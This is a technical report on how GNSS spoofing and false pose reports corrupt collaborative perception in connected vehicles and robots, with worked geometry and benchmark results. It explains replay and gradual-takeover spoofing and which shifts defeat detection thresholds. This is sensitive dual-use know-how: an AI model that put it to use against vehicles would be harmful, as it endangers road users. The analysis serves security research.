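# GPS spoofing against multi-agent perception: how false relative poses corrupt sensor fusion in connected vehicles and robots

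## What do connected vehicles and robots share, and why does relative pose matter?

In collaborative perception, several agents combine their sensor data to detect objects that one agent alone would miss. An agent can be a car, a robot, a drone or a roadside unit (a set of fixed sensors beside the road). The technique works only if the receiving agent knows each sender's position and orientation relative to itself, called the relative pose. Outdoors, agents often rely on satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes the American GPS) to determine relative pose. An attacker can spoof GNSS by sending false signals that make an agent's GNSS receiver compute a wrong position or time. Other agents then put the deceived agent's genuine sensor data in the wrong place.

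Suppose a car is driving north along a city street. A truck parked at the right-hand kerb hides the mouth of a side street, where a second car is about to pull out. A third vehicle, coming the other way, has a clear view of the second car and transmits its sensor data. The northbound car, called the ego vehicle, receives these data and fuses them with its own. The oncoming vehicle is called a collaborator. The ego vehicle must work out where the hidden car is relative to itself. A large enough error to the left would put that car in the ego vehicle's lane, and an error to the right could put it inside a building.

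Robots face the same problem. *Multi-agent Collaborative Perception for Robotic Fleet* (Singh, Raut and Choudhary, 2024) describes robots with short sensing ranges working in warehouses with many blind corners. Indoor robots rarely receive satellite signals, though, so spoofing mainly affects outdoor robots.

### What the agents send

Most of the research uses LiDAR, a sensor that emits laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance. One sweep yields a point cloud, a list of points with coordinates relative to the sensor. The data in *V2V4Real* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) came from two cars with LiDAR units that return 1.2 million points a second, or about 120,000 per sweep.

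A detector, the neural network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, usually sorts these points into a grid first. In *V2X-Sim*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2022) divided the 64 by 64 m area around each vehicle into cells 25 cm wide and 40 cm high, and marked every cell that contained a point. The network turns such a grid into a feature map, which is also a grid seen from above. Each cell of the map still corresponds to a patch of road, but it now holds a list of numbers that summarise what the sensor recorded there. Training determines what the numbers mean, and a person cannot easily read them.

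In early fusion, collaborators send raw point clouds. The ego vehicle uses their relative poses to convert every point into its own coordinates, then merges the clouds and runs one detector on the result.

In intermediate fusion, collaborators send feature maps. In the *OPV2V* pipeline (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), the agents first broadcast their poses. Each collaborator then projects its point cloud into the ego vehicle's coordinates, extracts features, compresses them and sends them. Any pose error is therefore already in the feature map it sends. The ego vehicle then combines the features that different agents supply for the same cell. In other designs, the receiver does the conversion. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, CoBEVT, in which the ego vehicle realigns the feature maps after they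 arrive.

In late fusion, each agent runs its own detector and sends only the resulting boxes, each with a confidence score. The ego vehicle converts the boxes into its own coordinates and decides which ones describe the same object. One common rule, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *DAIR-V2X*, instead paired boxes by the distance between them. Late fusion uses the relative pose after detection, and a wrong pose can leave two boxes for a single car.

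The three types of fusion need very different amounts of bandwidth. In tests by Yu and colleagues, early fusion sent about 1.4 million bytes per frame and late fusion sent 336, a ratio of roughly 4,000. Researchers have mostly studied intermediate fusion. Wan and colleagues counted 71 studies of it, 15 of late fusion, 6 of early fusion and 6 of mixtures.

*6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes sending raw sensor data over vehicle networks as practically infeasible. The European standard message for collective perception instead carries a list of detected objects, which amounts to late fusion. The paper also reports that vehicle-to-vehicle communication has not yet been mass deployed. Attacks on intermediate fusion therefore target a research design, and their results may not carry over to the messages that vehicles are most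 likely to exchange first.

### Converting one agent's coordinates into another's

A pose consists of six numbers: the position x, y and z, and three angles for orientation. On a flat road, two position coordinates and the heading are enough. If both agents express their poses on the same map, the ego vehicle can convert a point p, measured from the collaborator, as follows:

p_ego = R_ego^T (R_cav p + t_cav − t_ego)

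Here t is an agent's position on the map, R is the rotation matrix that describes its orientation, and "cav" (connected and automated vehicle) refers to the collaborator. R_cav rotates the point from the collaborator's axes to the map's, and adding t_cav gives the point's position on the map. Subtracting t_ego gives its position relative to the ego vehicle, still in the map's axes. R_ego^T, the transpose of R_ego and also its inverse, then rotates the result into the ego vehicle's axes.

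In this worked example from the street scene, map coordinates list metres east, then metres north. Each vehicle's own coordinates list distance ahead, then distance to its left.

- The ego vehicle is at (100, 50) and faces north. The collaborator is at (96, 110) and faces south.
- The collaborator detects the hidden car 25 m ahead and 14 m to its left, so p = (25, 14).
- For a vehicle facing south, ahead is south and left is east. Rotation therefore gives (14, −25) in map directions.
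- Adding the collaborator's position gives (110, 85), the hidden car's place on the map.
- Subtracting the ego vehicle's position gives (10, 35), which is 10 m east and 35 m north.
- For a vehicle facing north, this becomes (35, −10): 35 m ahead and 10 m to the right.

If the collaborator had reported a position 3 m too far east, the formula would have put the car 13 m to the right and shifted every other point from that collaborator by the same 3 m. The formula uses only the difference t_cav − t_ego, so an equal error in the ego vehicle's position would displace the points just as far.

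Software usually combines the whole operation into one 4 × 4 matrix. *AdvGPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of deliberately harmful pose errors, uses this form. The matrix's rotation part, R_ego^T R_cav, and its translation part, R_ego^T (t_cav − t_ego), together make up the relative pose.

### Where poses come from

A GNSS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites, then solves for its three coordinates and the error of its clock. Under an open sky, an ordinary receiver is typically accurate to within a few metres. Tall buildings reduce this accuracy by blocking some signals and reflecting others. A single antenna gives only a position, so a vehicle has to get its orientation from its motion, a second antenna or other sensors.

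Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) adds corrections from a reference station at a known location. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports centimetre-level accuracy for RTK. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation to update the pose estimate between satellite fixes. Their error grows with the time since the last fix and depends heavily on sensor quality, so they have no single accuracy figure. Map matching compares the current LiDAR scan or camera image with a stored map. With a good, current map, it can often locate a vehicle to within 10 to 20 centimetres, but it does poorly where the surroundings have few distinct features. A related method, simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), builds the map as the vehicle moves.

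Automated vehicles normally combine several of these sources in software and share the resulting pose estimate. Papers on collaborative perception often call this estimate "GPS pose". AdvGPS, by Li and colleagues, applies the term to all six pose values, including three angles that an ordinary GPS receiver does not measure. It also gives average real-world "GPS" errors of 1.118 m in horizontal position, 1.395 m in height and 0.141° in heading. For these figures it cites a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues of a system that integrates inertial navigation, GNSS and SLAM.

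An experiment that adds a one-metre "GPS error" to a pose changes the final output of the localisation system. It doesn't show whether a false radio signal could have caused that error, because data from the other sensors might have prevented it.

### How researchers score detection

Researchers judge whether a detection is correct by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover. For example, if both boxes are 4 m long and 2 m wide when seen from above, and one is shifted 1 m lengthwise, they overlap on 6 m² and together cover 10 m², so their IoU is 0.6. That detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.7.

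Average precision (AP) combines many such decisions into one score. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Ranking the predictions by confidence and working down the list gives a curve of precision against recall. AP is essentially the area under that curve and ranges from 0 to 1. A misplaced box can count as two errors, a false detection and a missed object. But AP pools all objects, so it does not show whether a missed object was a distant parked car or a car about to pull out.

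Xu and colleagues compared the fusion types on their real V2V4Real recordings. The row for intermediate fusion gives the range over five methods.

| Data used by the ego vehicle | Data sent per frame | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 | AP at IoU 0.5, objects 50–100 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own LiDAR only | 0 | 0.398 | 0.220 | 0.048 |
| Late fusion | 0.003 MB | 0.550 | 0.267 | 0.362 |
| Early fusion | 0.96 MB | 0.597 | 0.321 | 0.476 |
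| Intermediate fusion | 0.20 MB | 0.607–0.665 | 0.318–0.369 | 0.328–0.491 |

The largest gains are at long range, where the ego vehicle alone detects almost nothing. Its own-LiDAR score is also the natural baseline for judging an attack, because once a wrong pose pushes the fused score below it, the ego vehicle would do better to ignore its collaborators. The fused score can be lower even without an attack. For objects within 30 m, at the stricter threshold of 0.7, late fusion scored 0.368 and the ego vehicle's own LiDAR scored 0.426. Misaligned boxes are a plausible cause, since the recordings contain ordinary pose and timing errors, but the benchmark does not isolate their effect.

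Four datasets recur in this research:

- **OPV2V** (simulated): Xu and colleagues generated 11,464 frames with two to seven connected vehicles in each, including about 600 frames in a digital copy of Culver City, Los Angeles.
- **V2X-Sim** (simulated): Li and colleagues generated 10,000 frames at road junctions, with two to five vehicles and one roadside unit.
- **DAIR-V2X** (real): Yu and colleagues recorded a vehicle and roadside sensors at 28 junctions in Beijing, and used about 9,300 synchronised pairs of frames for their collaborative benchmark.
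- **V2V4Real** (real): Xu and colleagues drove a Tesla and a Ford together over 410 km of road in Ohio and released 20,000 LiDAR frames.

These collections are several years old but remain in use; *ViCo3D* (2026), for instance, reports results on DAIR-V2X.

Wan and colleagues found 67 studies that used synthetic datasets and only 3 that ran real-world experiments. They note that simulators supply exact positions, so a simulated attack starts from a pose with no error. Real recordings start from less exact poses. For DAIR-V2X, Yu and colleagues combined GPS and inertial data with SLAM and a local map, then checked the calibration by hand. In V2V4Real, the boxes that annotators drew around the same object from the two cars did not quite coincide, and Xu and colleagues kept the ego vehicle's version as the ground truth.

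Detection scores do not transfer well between simulation and real roads either. AttFuse, an intermediate-fusion method, reached an AP of 0.647 on V2V4Real after training on that dataset, but 0.225 after training only on OPV2V, which is simulated. A drop in AP measured in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how large the drop would be on a real road.

### Three attackers

A radio attacker transmits false satellite signals to an agent's receiver. If the onboard localisation accepts the false position, the agent becomes a spoofed collaborator, an honest agent that shares genuine sensor data but reports a wrong pose. A digital signature on its messages would not help, because it verifies who sent the pose, not whether the pose is correct. The attacker can also target the ego vehicle's own receiver. In either case, the attacker controls the pose only indirectly, because the result depends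 on how the localisation software processes the signals.

Another attacker controls a collaborator and has it report a false pose. This dishonest collaborator needs no fake radio signals. It can choose all six pose numbers afresh in every frame, and no localisation software filters them. Experiments often don't distinguish this attack from radio spoofing. Li and colleagues present AdvGPS as an attack through GPS signals, but their method edits the six pose numbers directly, which a radio attacker may not be able to do.

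The remaining attacker falsifies the shared data instead of the pose. Singh and colleagues describe research on such attacks against agents that exchange feature maps, and *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) covers fabricated data more broadly. Changing individual cells of a feature map gives an attacker far more freedom than a false pose does, because a false pose can only shift and rotate a collaborator's genuine data as a rigid block. The rest of this report is mainly about radio spoofing and false pose reports, and discusses falsified features for comparison.

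## How much does a wrong pose harm detection?

A sideways error of 0.67 m is enough to make a correctly detected car count as a miss at an IoU threshold of 0.5. In *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) added random errors of about 0.6 m and 0.6° to agents' poses. For fusion methods without pose correction, AP fell by between 0.015 and 0.668, depending on the method, the dataset and the IoU threshold. Later tests show that the poses used in training matter just as much.

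### How a pose error moves shared data

In the conversion formula, p_ego = R_ego^T (R_cav p + t_cav − t_ego), an error δ in the collaborator's position t_cav moves every point by R_ego^T δ. Rotation preserves length, so each of the collaborator's points shifts by the length of δ, whether the object is near or far.

A heading error rotates the collaborator's data around the collaborator's position. The reported position of an object at distance r from the collaborator shifts by 2r sin(ε/2), which is about r × ε for a small error ε in radians. A one-degree error shifts an object 50 m from the collaborator by 0.87 m and an object 100 m away by 1.75 m. The hidden car in the street scene, 28.7 m from the collaborator, would shift by 0.50 m. An object close to the ego vehicle can still shift a long way if it is far from the collaborator.

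Errors in the other two angles, roll and pitch, tilt the data and matter most for drones. *V2U4Real* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded data from a car and a drone flying 50 m above the ground. The drone's roll and pitch changed by up to 10° between frames, while the car's mostly stayed within 2°. At a height of 50 m, a tilt error of 1° shifts the apparent position of the ground directly below the drone by 0.87 m. Tests of pose noise usually change only x, y and heading, not roll, pitch or height.

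An error in the ego vehicle's pose misplaces the data from every collaborator. A position error shifts all the data equally, in the direction opposite to the error. A heading error rotates the data around the ego vehicle, so the displacement grows with distance. The ego vehicle's own sensor data stay in place because the formula isn't applied to them. The collaborators' data therefore still line up with each other, but not with the ego vehicle's data.

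If both agents' positions are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, t_cav − t_ego does not change, so the shared data land in the right place even though both agents have the wrong map position. Equal heading errors cancel only partly. The relative orientation is still correct, but the formula rotates the line from one agent to the other by that error. The agents in the street scene are 60 m apart, so a 1° heading error in both agents would shift all of the collaborator's data by 1.05 m.

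If two agents' positions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 m on each axis, the error in their relative position has a standard deviation of 0.85 m on each axis. Half of these relative errors shift the data by more than 1.0 m.

### How far a box can move and still count

Take a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, seen from above, and a copy of its box shifted by a distance s. If the shift runs parallel to a side of length L, the overlap shrinks in proportion to L − s and the combined area grows in proportion to L + s, so

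IoU = (L − s) / (L + s).

The IoU therefore falls to a threshold τ when s = L(1 − τ)/(1 + τ). The table includes a shift of 1.118 m, the average horizontal error that the AdvGPS study cites.

| Direction of shift | IoU after 0.5 m | IoU after 1.118 m | Shift that lowers IoU to 0.7 | Shift that lowers IoU to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways (L = 2 m) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.35 m | 0.67 m |
| Lengthwise (L = 4.5 m) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 m | 1.50 m |

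A car can therefore move more than twice as far lengthwise as sideways before it fails the same threshold. This makes heading errors particularly harmful on a straight road. They move cars at right angles to the collaborator's line of sight, so the cars ahead of it shift sideways. With a 1° error, a car fails the 0.7 threshold at a range of about 20 m and the 0.5 threshold at about 38 m.

Smaller objects tolerate less position error. A pedestrian's box 0.6 m across drops to an IoU of 0.5 after a shift of 0.2 m. Height errors can also greatly reduce IoU when overlap is measured by volume. AdvGPS cites an average height error of 1.395 m, which would leave a car 1.5 m tall with an IoU of 0.04 even if its horizontal position were perfect.

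These figures assume that the box was perfect before the pose error moved it. Real detectors' boxes are already slightly off, so most can tolerate less additional error.

### Missed objects, duplicates and displaced boxes

The shifted-box calculation applies most directly to an object that only the collaborator detects. *Long-SCOPE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides such objects into those that the ego vehicle's detector missed and those that the ego vehicle cannot see. In both cases the ego vehicle has no detection of its own to compare with the collaborator's, so the fused result can contain a well-formed, high-confidence box in the wrong place.

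When both agents detect an object, the ego vehicle's own data still show its correct position, but the pose error shifts the other agent's data. In late fusion, the outcome depends on how the software matches the two agents' boxes. Non-maximum suppression may delete the correct box and keep the displaced one. If the boxes no longer overlap enough, both remain and the object appears twice.

Pairing boxes by distance can also merge two different cars into one, because a displaced box may lie closer to a neighbouring car than to its own counterpart. Wang and colleagues found such mismatches when an algorithm chose one-to-one pairs mainly by distance. They also describe an earlier system that pairs only objects within 30 m, or even 15 m, of the ego vehicle and passes on all others unpaired. This avoids wrong pairs at long range but produces duplicates there.

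In early fusion, the merged point cloud contains two copies of the car's surface, which can look like one oversized car or two cars close together. In intermediate fusion, a cell that contains car features from one agent may receive empty-road features from the other. The combined features can then be too weak to produce a detection at the true position, or strong enough to produce an extra one beside it. The effect depends on how the method combines features. F-Cooper, one of the first intermediate-fusion methods, takes the largest value that any agent supplies for a cell, so it keeps a strong response even when that response is in the wrong place. Attention-based methods weight each agent's features and can give less weight to those that do not fit.

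Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found both missed objects and duplicates when they combined pose noise with communication delay in *CoAnchor*. Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) showed duplicated and shifted boxes among closely spaced vehicles, with a 500 ms delay and pose noise of 0.3 m and 0.3°, in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*. A duplicate lowers only precision, because the correct box still counts, but a displaced box can lower both precision and recall.

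### Tests with random pose errors

Lu and colleagues developed CoAlign, which corrects poses before fusion, and compared it with methods that do not. They drew errors in x, y and heading from a normal distribution centred on zero. The table shows four methods without pose correction. Each pair of numbers gives the AP without added noise, then with standard deviations of 0.6 m in x and y and 0.6° in heading.

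| Method | OPV2V, IoU 0.5 | OPV2V, IoU 0.7 | DAIR-V2X, IoU 0.5 | DAIR-V2X, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Cooper | 0.834 → 0.604 | 0.602 → 0.376 | 0.734 → 0.692 | 0.559 → 0.538 |
| V2VNet | 0.935 → 0.841 | 0.740 → 0.504 | 0.664 → 0.599 | 0.402 → 0.350 |
| DiscoNet | 0.916 → 0.862 | 0.791 → 0.733 | 0.736 → 0.697 | 0.583 → 0.566 |
| AttFuse | 0.943 → 0.899 | 0.827 → 0.765 | 0.733 → 0.697 | 0.553 → 0.538 |

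On OPV2V, a single agent reached an AP of 0.703 at IoU 0.7. V2VNet fell below that, to 0.686, at the smallest noise level (0.2 m and 0.2°). DiscoNet and AttFuse stayed above the single-agent score even at 0.6 m and 0.6°. F-Cooper scored below it without added noise, so pose errors don't fully explain its low score.

Late fusion lost far more. Its AP at IoU 0.7 on OPV2V was 0.907 with exact poses, 0.490 at the 0.2 level and 0.239 at the 0.6 level. Even the 0.2 level matters at this threshold, since a heading error of 0.2° displaces an object 100 m away by 0.35 m. Late fusion also combines finished boxes by fixed rules, whereas Lu and colleagues trained all the intermediate-fusion networks with noise of 0.2 m and 0.2°, so those networks could adjust to imperfect alignment before the test.

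Losses were much smaller on DAIR-V2X, where V2VNet's AP at IoU 0.7 fell by 0.052, compared with 0.236 on OPV2V. Lu and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but several differences between the datasets may have contributed. OPV2V can have as many as six collaborators, each with its own error, while DAIR-V2X has one. The evaluated area extended 140 m ahead and behind on OPV2V and 100 m on DAIR-V2X, and heading errors displace distant objects the most. DAIR-V2X's real recordings also already contain some pose error, so a small extra error changes the total less.

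The shape of the noise distribution made little difference. Lu and colleagues repeated the DAIR-V2X test with Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often than normal noise does. V2VNet's AP at IoU 0.7 fell from 0.401 to 0.342, only slightly more than it did with normal noise.

### How training and data sharing affect the loss

*RSSA* (2026) compares training on unmodified poses with training on noisy ones, using the same network in both cases. The network includes a module that accounts for the expected pose error. The training noise had standard deviations of 0.2–0.4 m in position and 0.2–0.4° in heading. The datasets are V2XSet (simulated) and V2X-Real (real recordings). The scores are AP at IoU 0.7, with overlap measured from above, and the column headings give the test noise in metres and degrees.

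| Dataset and training poses | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2XSet, unmodified | 0.832 | 0.628 | 0.411 | 0.340 | 0.342 |
| V2XSet, noisy | 0.787 | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.683 |
| V2X-Real, unmodified | 0.615 | 0.518 | 0.413 | 0.387 | 0.413 |
| V2X-Real, noisy | 0.606 | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.564 | 0.541 |

At the 0.4 level on V2XSet, the network trained on exact poses lost 0.421 AP, and the one trained on noisy poses lost 0.050. A reported loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training conditions. Training on noisy poses also lowered AP when the test poses were exact, by 0.046 on V2XSet and 0.009 on V2X-Real.

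The V2X-Real results also suggest that real data make a network only partly tolerant of pose errors. Without noisy training, the network lost less on V2X-Real than on V2XSet, but still lost a third of its AP at the 0.4 level. Yazgan and colleagues found a smaller effect on DAIR-V2X. They trained their network with random delays, and their training settings include no pose noise. In a test with an average delay of 300 ms, its AP at IoU 0.7 fell from 0.640 to 0.589 when they added noise of 0.5 m and 0.5°. Their network uses several past frames, so the two results are not directly comparable.

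Detection also depends on how agents share features. In OPV2V, collaborators convert their points to the ego vehicle's coordinates before extracting features, an arrangement *RSSA* calls handshake sharing. In broadcast sharing, the ego vehicle realigns the finished feature maps. This moves each cell but leaves its values unchanged. If those values encode a car's direction relative to the collaborator, the detector will interpret it as relative to the ego vehicle. Broadcast sharing can therefore produce errors even when the pose is exact.

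Handshake sharing avoids this problem but depends more on accurate poses. With the CoBEVT network on V2XSet, its AP at IoU 0.7 fell from 0.812 without pose noise to 0.503 at noise level 0.4, below broadcast sharing's 0.610, and to 0.426 at level 1.0. Missing data reduced AP less than these pose errors did. When *RSSA* tested handshake sharing with a 75% chance of dropping a collaborator's data, AP was 0.692.

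Spoofing can push a position steadily in one direction, so random errors centred on zero model it imperfectly. *RSSA* also tested a constant bias added to random noise of 0.4 m and 0.4°. A bias of 0.6 m and 0.6° lowered the handshake score from 0.503 to 0.418 and the broadcast score from 0.610 to 0.601. The paper does not specify whether every agent received the same bias. If so, position biases in shared map coordinates would have cancelled out between vehicles, and the test would underestimate the effect of spoofing one agent. Neither kind of test covers an attacker who chooses the most harmful direction.

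Other tests from 2026 show that large losses are still possible. *HyDRA* (2026) tests agents with different detector architectures. At a noise level of 0.4, AP at IoU 0.7 fell from 0.232 to 0.047 for late fusion and from 0.326 to 0.162 for HEAL, an intermediate-fusion method. Some other methods without explicit pose correction were less affected.

In the CoAnchor study, Li and colleagues tested fusion methods on V2V4Real with pose noise of 0.6 m and 0.6° on each agent and a delay of 200 ms. The AP of V2X-ViT at IoU 0.5 fell from 0.783 to 0.538, and that of CoST, another fusion method, fell from 0.741 to 0.518. Two detectors that used only the ego vehicle's data scored 0.599 and 0.622, so both fusion methods did worse than no collaboration. The delay also contributed to the drop, since a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.8 m in 200 ms, more than most of the position errors in the test.

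### How evaluation choices change the result

In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) ran one family of detectors on V2X-Sim, DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real. They added pose noise only on V2X-Sim and only to the vehicles, leaving the roadside unit's pose exact. They compared a network trained on noisy poses with a variant that also used the roadside unit to correct the vehicles' poses.

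Without correction, the network's AP at IoU 0.5 fell from about 0.90 to 0.85 as position noise rose from 0 to 0.6 m. With correction, it fell from 0.91 to 0.82 as noise rose to 1.0 m. The two versions differed by about 0.01 at every noise level where both were tested.

Correction may have helped so little because the network could already rely on data from a roadside unit with no pose error, and because V2X-Sim places vehicles so densely that several agents often see the same object. Removing the roadside unit from a network trained on exact poses lowered AP from 0.948 to 0.947, while removing all collaborators lowered it to 0.884. Just 5.8% of the space occupied by labelled objects was in areas that only the roadside unit could see.

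The same redundancy made the network resistant to random noise. Adding noise to one collaborator's features reduced AP by only 0.007, compared with 0.009 when that collaborator was removed. Zhao and colleagues did not optimise the corruption to cause harm or test an error in the roadside unit's pose. They regard results from this setting as best-case figures. On a large real corridor they cite, connected vehicles made up about 6% of traffic, so a real ego vehicle would often have few other viewpoints to compensate for a bad one.

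Their main finding on real data was that the measured benefit of collaboration depends heavily on the test. In their first evaluation on V2X-Real, they merged all object classes and counted only objects within a 76.8 m window. Collaboration raised AP from 0.194 to 0.210. Published results under the official rules, which keep three classes separate and extend the range to 100 m, show a rise from 0.212 to 0.358. The networks in the two comparisons had different amounts of training, so the rules do not account for the whole difference.

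A narrow window would also tend to understate the damage from pose errors, because it excludes the distant objects that only a collaborator sees and that heading errors displace the most. Pedestrians' small boxes tolerate little displacement, but merging classes could hide the damage to pedestrian detection among the results for more numerous vehicles.

The choice of frames also matters. In 27% of the frames in V2X-Real's validation set, the ego vehicle had no collaborator within 70 m. This was true of only 7 of the 1,253 test frames that Zhao and colleagues analysed, although they did not record the communication range for that run. A collaborator's pose error can't do harm in a frame without collaborators, so the same error could appear less damaging on the validation set. In that set, the roadside unit seemed to help about 17 times as much when no other connected vehicle was nearby. The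 ratio was 3.3 on the broader test set and 1.7 within a single scene.

Small differences between methods may be due to chance. Training the same network twice gave average scores of 0.403 and 0.390 on V2X-Real, so a drop in score of 0.01 in a single run is no larger than the variation between those two runs.

The study's results on DAIR-V2X may also help explain the mild losses there. Adding the roadside unit raised AP at IoU 0.5 from 0.685 to 0.756, so a network that can largely ignore a misplaced collaborator should lose no more than about 0.07. This is only a rough guide, because Zhao and colleagues split the dataset differently from Lu and colleagues.

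### Pose errors in real datasets

Li and colleagues estimated the alignment errors in V2U4Real and V2V4Real by comparing the boxes that annotators drew around the same object in two agents' data. The table gives the mean difference, then the standard deviation.

| Dataset | x | y | z | Heading | IoU deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real | 7.0 / 48.4 | 0.6 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.05° / 1.5° | 2.4% / 11.0% |
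| V2U4Real | 2.4 / 6.8 | 1.6 / 2.9 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 0.1° / 1.5° | 4.6% / 11.6% |

The paper is almost certainly wrong to give x, y and z in metres. Boxes 7 m apart would not overlap, yet the mean IoU deviation for V2V4Real is only 2.4%. Centimetres fit much better. For a car 4.5 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m tall, shifts of 2.4, 1.6 and 1.0 cm would reduce the IoU by about 4%, close to the 4.6% that Li and colleagues report for V2U4Real.

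The average misalignment is small in both datasets, but in V2V4Real the standard deviation is 48 cm along x and 20 cm along y. Errors of that size can push a car below the 0.7 threshold. The 1.5° spread in heading probably comes more from differences in how annotators drew the boxes than from errors in the agents' headings. A real heading error of 1.5° would move an object 50 m away by 1.3 m, far more than the spread in position for V2U4Real.

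These measurements probably understate the errors that vehicles would face in normal use. V2U4Real started from RTK positions, then aligned the point clouds with software and adjusted them by hand. A moving vehicle has to fuse each frame within a fraction of a second, so it cannot rely on manual correction.

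## How can false satellite signals change a relative pose?

A GNSS receiver computes its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, so an attacker who controls those times can control the computed position. The effect on a relative pose depends on which agents follow the false signals. If only one does, its whole position error enters the relative pose. If one transmitter captures both agents, they usually compute the same position, so the distance between them appears to be zero. A more elaborate attack can shift the computed positions of a whole group while leaving the relative poses almost unchanged.

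### From travel times to a position

Each satellite broadcasts the time and a description of its orbit, which tells the receiver where the satellite was when the signal left. Travel time multiplied by the speed of light, c, gives the distance. The receiver's own clock is inexpensive, however, and differs from satellite time by an unknown amount δ. The measured distance, called a pseudorange, includes that clock error:

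R_i = |S_i − L| + c δ

Here S_i is the position of satellite i and L is the position of the receiver. L has three coordinates and δ is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Light travels 0.3 m in a nanosecond, so a clock error of one microsecond adds 300 m to every pseudorange. This does not move the computed position, because the solution assigns any error common to all satellites to the clock. Only the differences between pseudoranges determine position. Delaying one signal by 10 nanoseconds therefore changes the computed position, but delaying all of them equally changes only the computed time.

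Each GPS satellite transmits its own repeating code, and a receiver finds the satellite by matching that code. Civilian signals are easy to imitate because their codes and message formats are public, so that manufacturers can build receivers. The basic civilian GPS signal carries no proof of origin. It is also very weak when it reaches the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower it. Military GPS uses secret codes, so an attacker cannot generate its signals but can still record, delay and rebroadcast them.

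### Jamming, replay and gradual takeover

Jamming floods the satellite frequencies with interference and blocks the genuine signals, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs services for the Galileo satellite system. A jammed receiver typically reports no position. The agent can then rely on its other sensors or stop sharing data. If it stops sharing, the ego vehicle loses the benefit of collaboration but does not receive misplaced objects.

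In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them without altering the messages they carry. The receiver computes the position of the antenna that made the recording, and its clock falls behind by the length of the delay. An attacker who can separate the satellites' signals can also delay each one by a different amount, which changes the pseudorange differences and therefore the computed position.

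A gradual takeover begins with false signals that closely match the genuine ones at the receiver's location. Once the receiver follows the false signals, the attacker slowly changes their relative delays, and the computed position drifts away. *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, 2011) tested this on one commercial receiver. A signal generator produced both the genuine and the false signals and fed them to the receiver by cable. When the signals matched closely, the receiver switched over without losing its position, but a poor match made its position jump or made it lose the satellites for a while, either of which could serve as a warning. Because the researchers tested only one receiver, they did not present their limits as general.

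Gradual takeover is the greatest concern for collaborative perception because a slow drift has no visible jump and can still reach the 0.67 m sideways error that turns a correct detection into a miss. Simple software could reject a jump of several kilometres, which would put a collaborator's data far outside the area that the ego vehicle evaluates.

### Why one transmitter sends every receiver to the same point

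Tippenhauer and colleagues proved that an attacker with a single antenna can make any number of receivers compute the same chosen location, but cannot make them compute different locations. The proof follows from how a receiver separates position from clock error.

All the false signals leave the same antenna and follow the same path to any given receiver. Suppose one receiver is 60 m farther from the antenna than another. It gets every false signal 200 nanoseconds later, so all of its pseudoranges are 60 m longer. Their differences are the same as at the nearer receiver. Both receivers therefore compute the same position, and the extra 60 m goes into the clock error:

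δ_2 − δ_1 = (|P_2 − A| − |P_1 − A|) / c

A is the antenna's position, and P_1 and P_2 are the receivers' true positions. The two clock errors can differ by at most the time light takes to travel between the receivers.

Genuine signals behave differently because they come from many directions. A receiver that moves 60 m north gets closer to some satellites and farther from others, and it uses these unequal changes to calculate its movement. To preserve the distances between receivers, an attacker must reproduce them, which takes several antennas.

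To imitate one satellite for two receivers, the attacker needs a particular difference between their pseudoranges, so the attacker's antenna must be closer to one receiver than to the other by exactly that amount. The possible positions lie on a curved surface called a hyperboloid. A third receiver adds another hyperboloid, and the antenna must lie on the curve where the two meet. A fourth receiver leaves at most two possible points, and five or more leave at most one. These restrictions apply separately to each imitated satellite.

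If a group keeps its exact formation, the one remaining point is the satellite's claimed position, moved and rotated in the opposite way to the group. If the attacker keeps the satellites' true orbit data, that point is about as far away as a real satellite. The required difference can never exceed the true distance between the two receivers.

An attacker could instead aim a separate set of signals at each receiver. The number of antennas would grow with the number of receivers, and each set of signals would have to reach only its target. Tippenhauer and colleagues note that the attacker would have to be very close to each receiver or use narrow, shielded beams.

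### What happens to the relative pose

The table shows the consequences for the street scene from the start of the report, in which the ego vehicle faces north. It assumes that both headings remain correct.

| Agents that follow the false signals | Collaborator's apparent position relative to the ego vehicle | Where the ego vehicle places the hidden car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 m north, 4 m west | 35 m ahead, 10 m right |
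| Collaborator only, shifted 3 m west | 60 m north, 7 m west | 35 m ahead, 7 m right |
| Both, sent to the same point | 0 m | 25 m behind, 14 m right |
| Both, shifted 3 m west | 60 m north, 4 m west | 35 m ahead, 10 m right |

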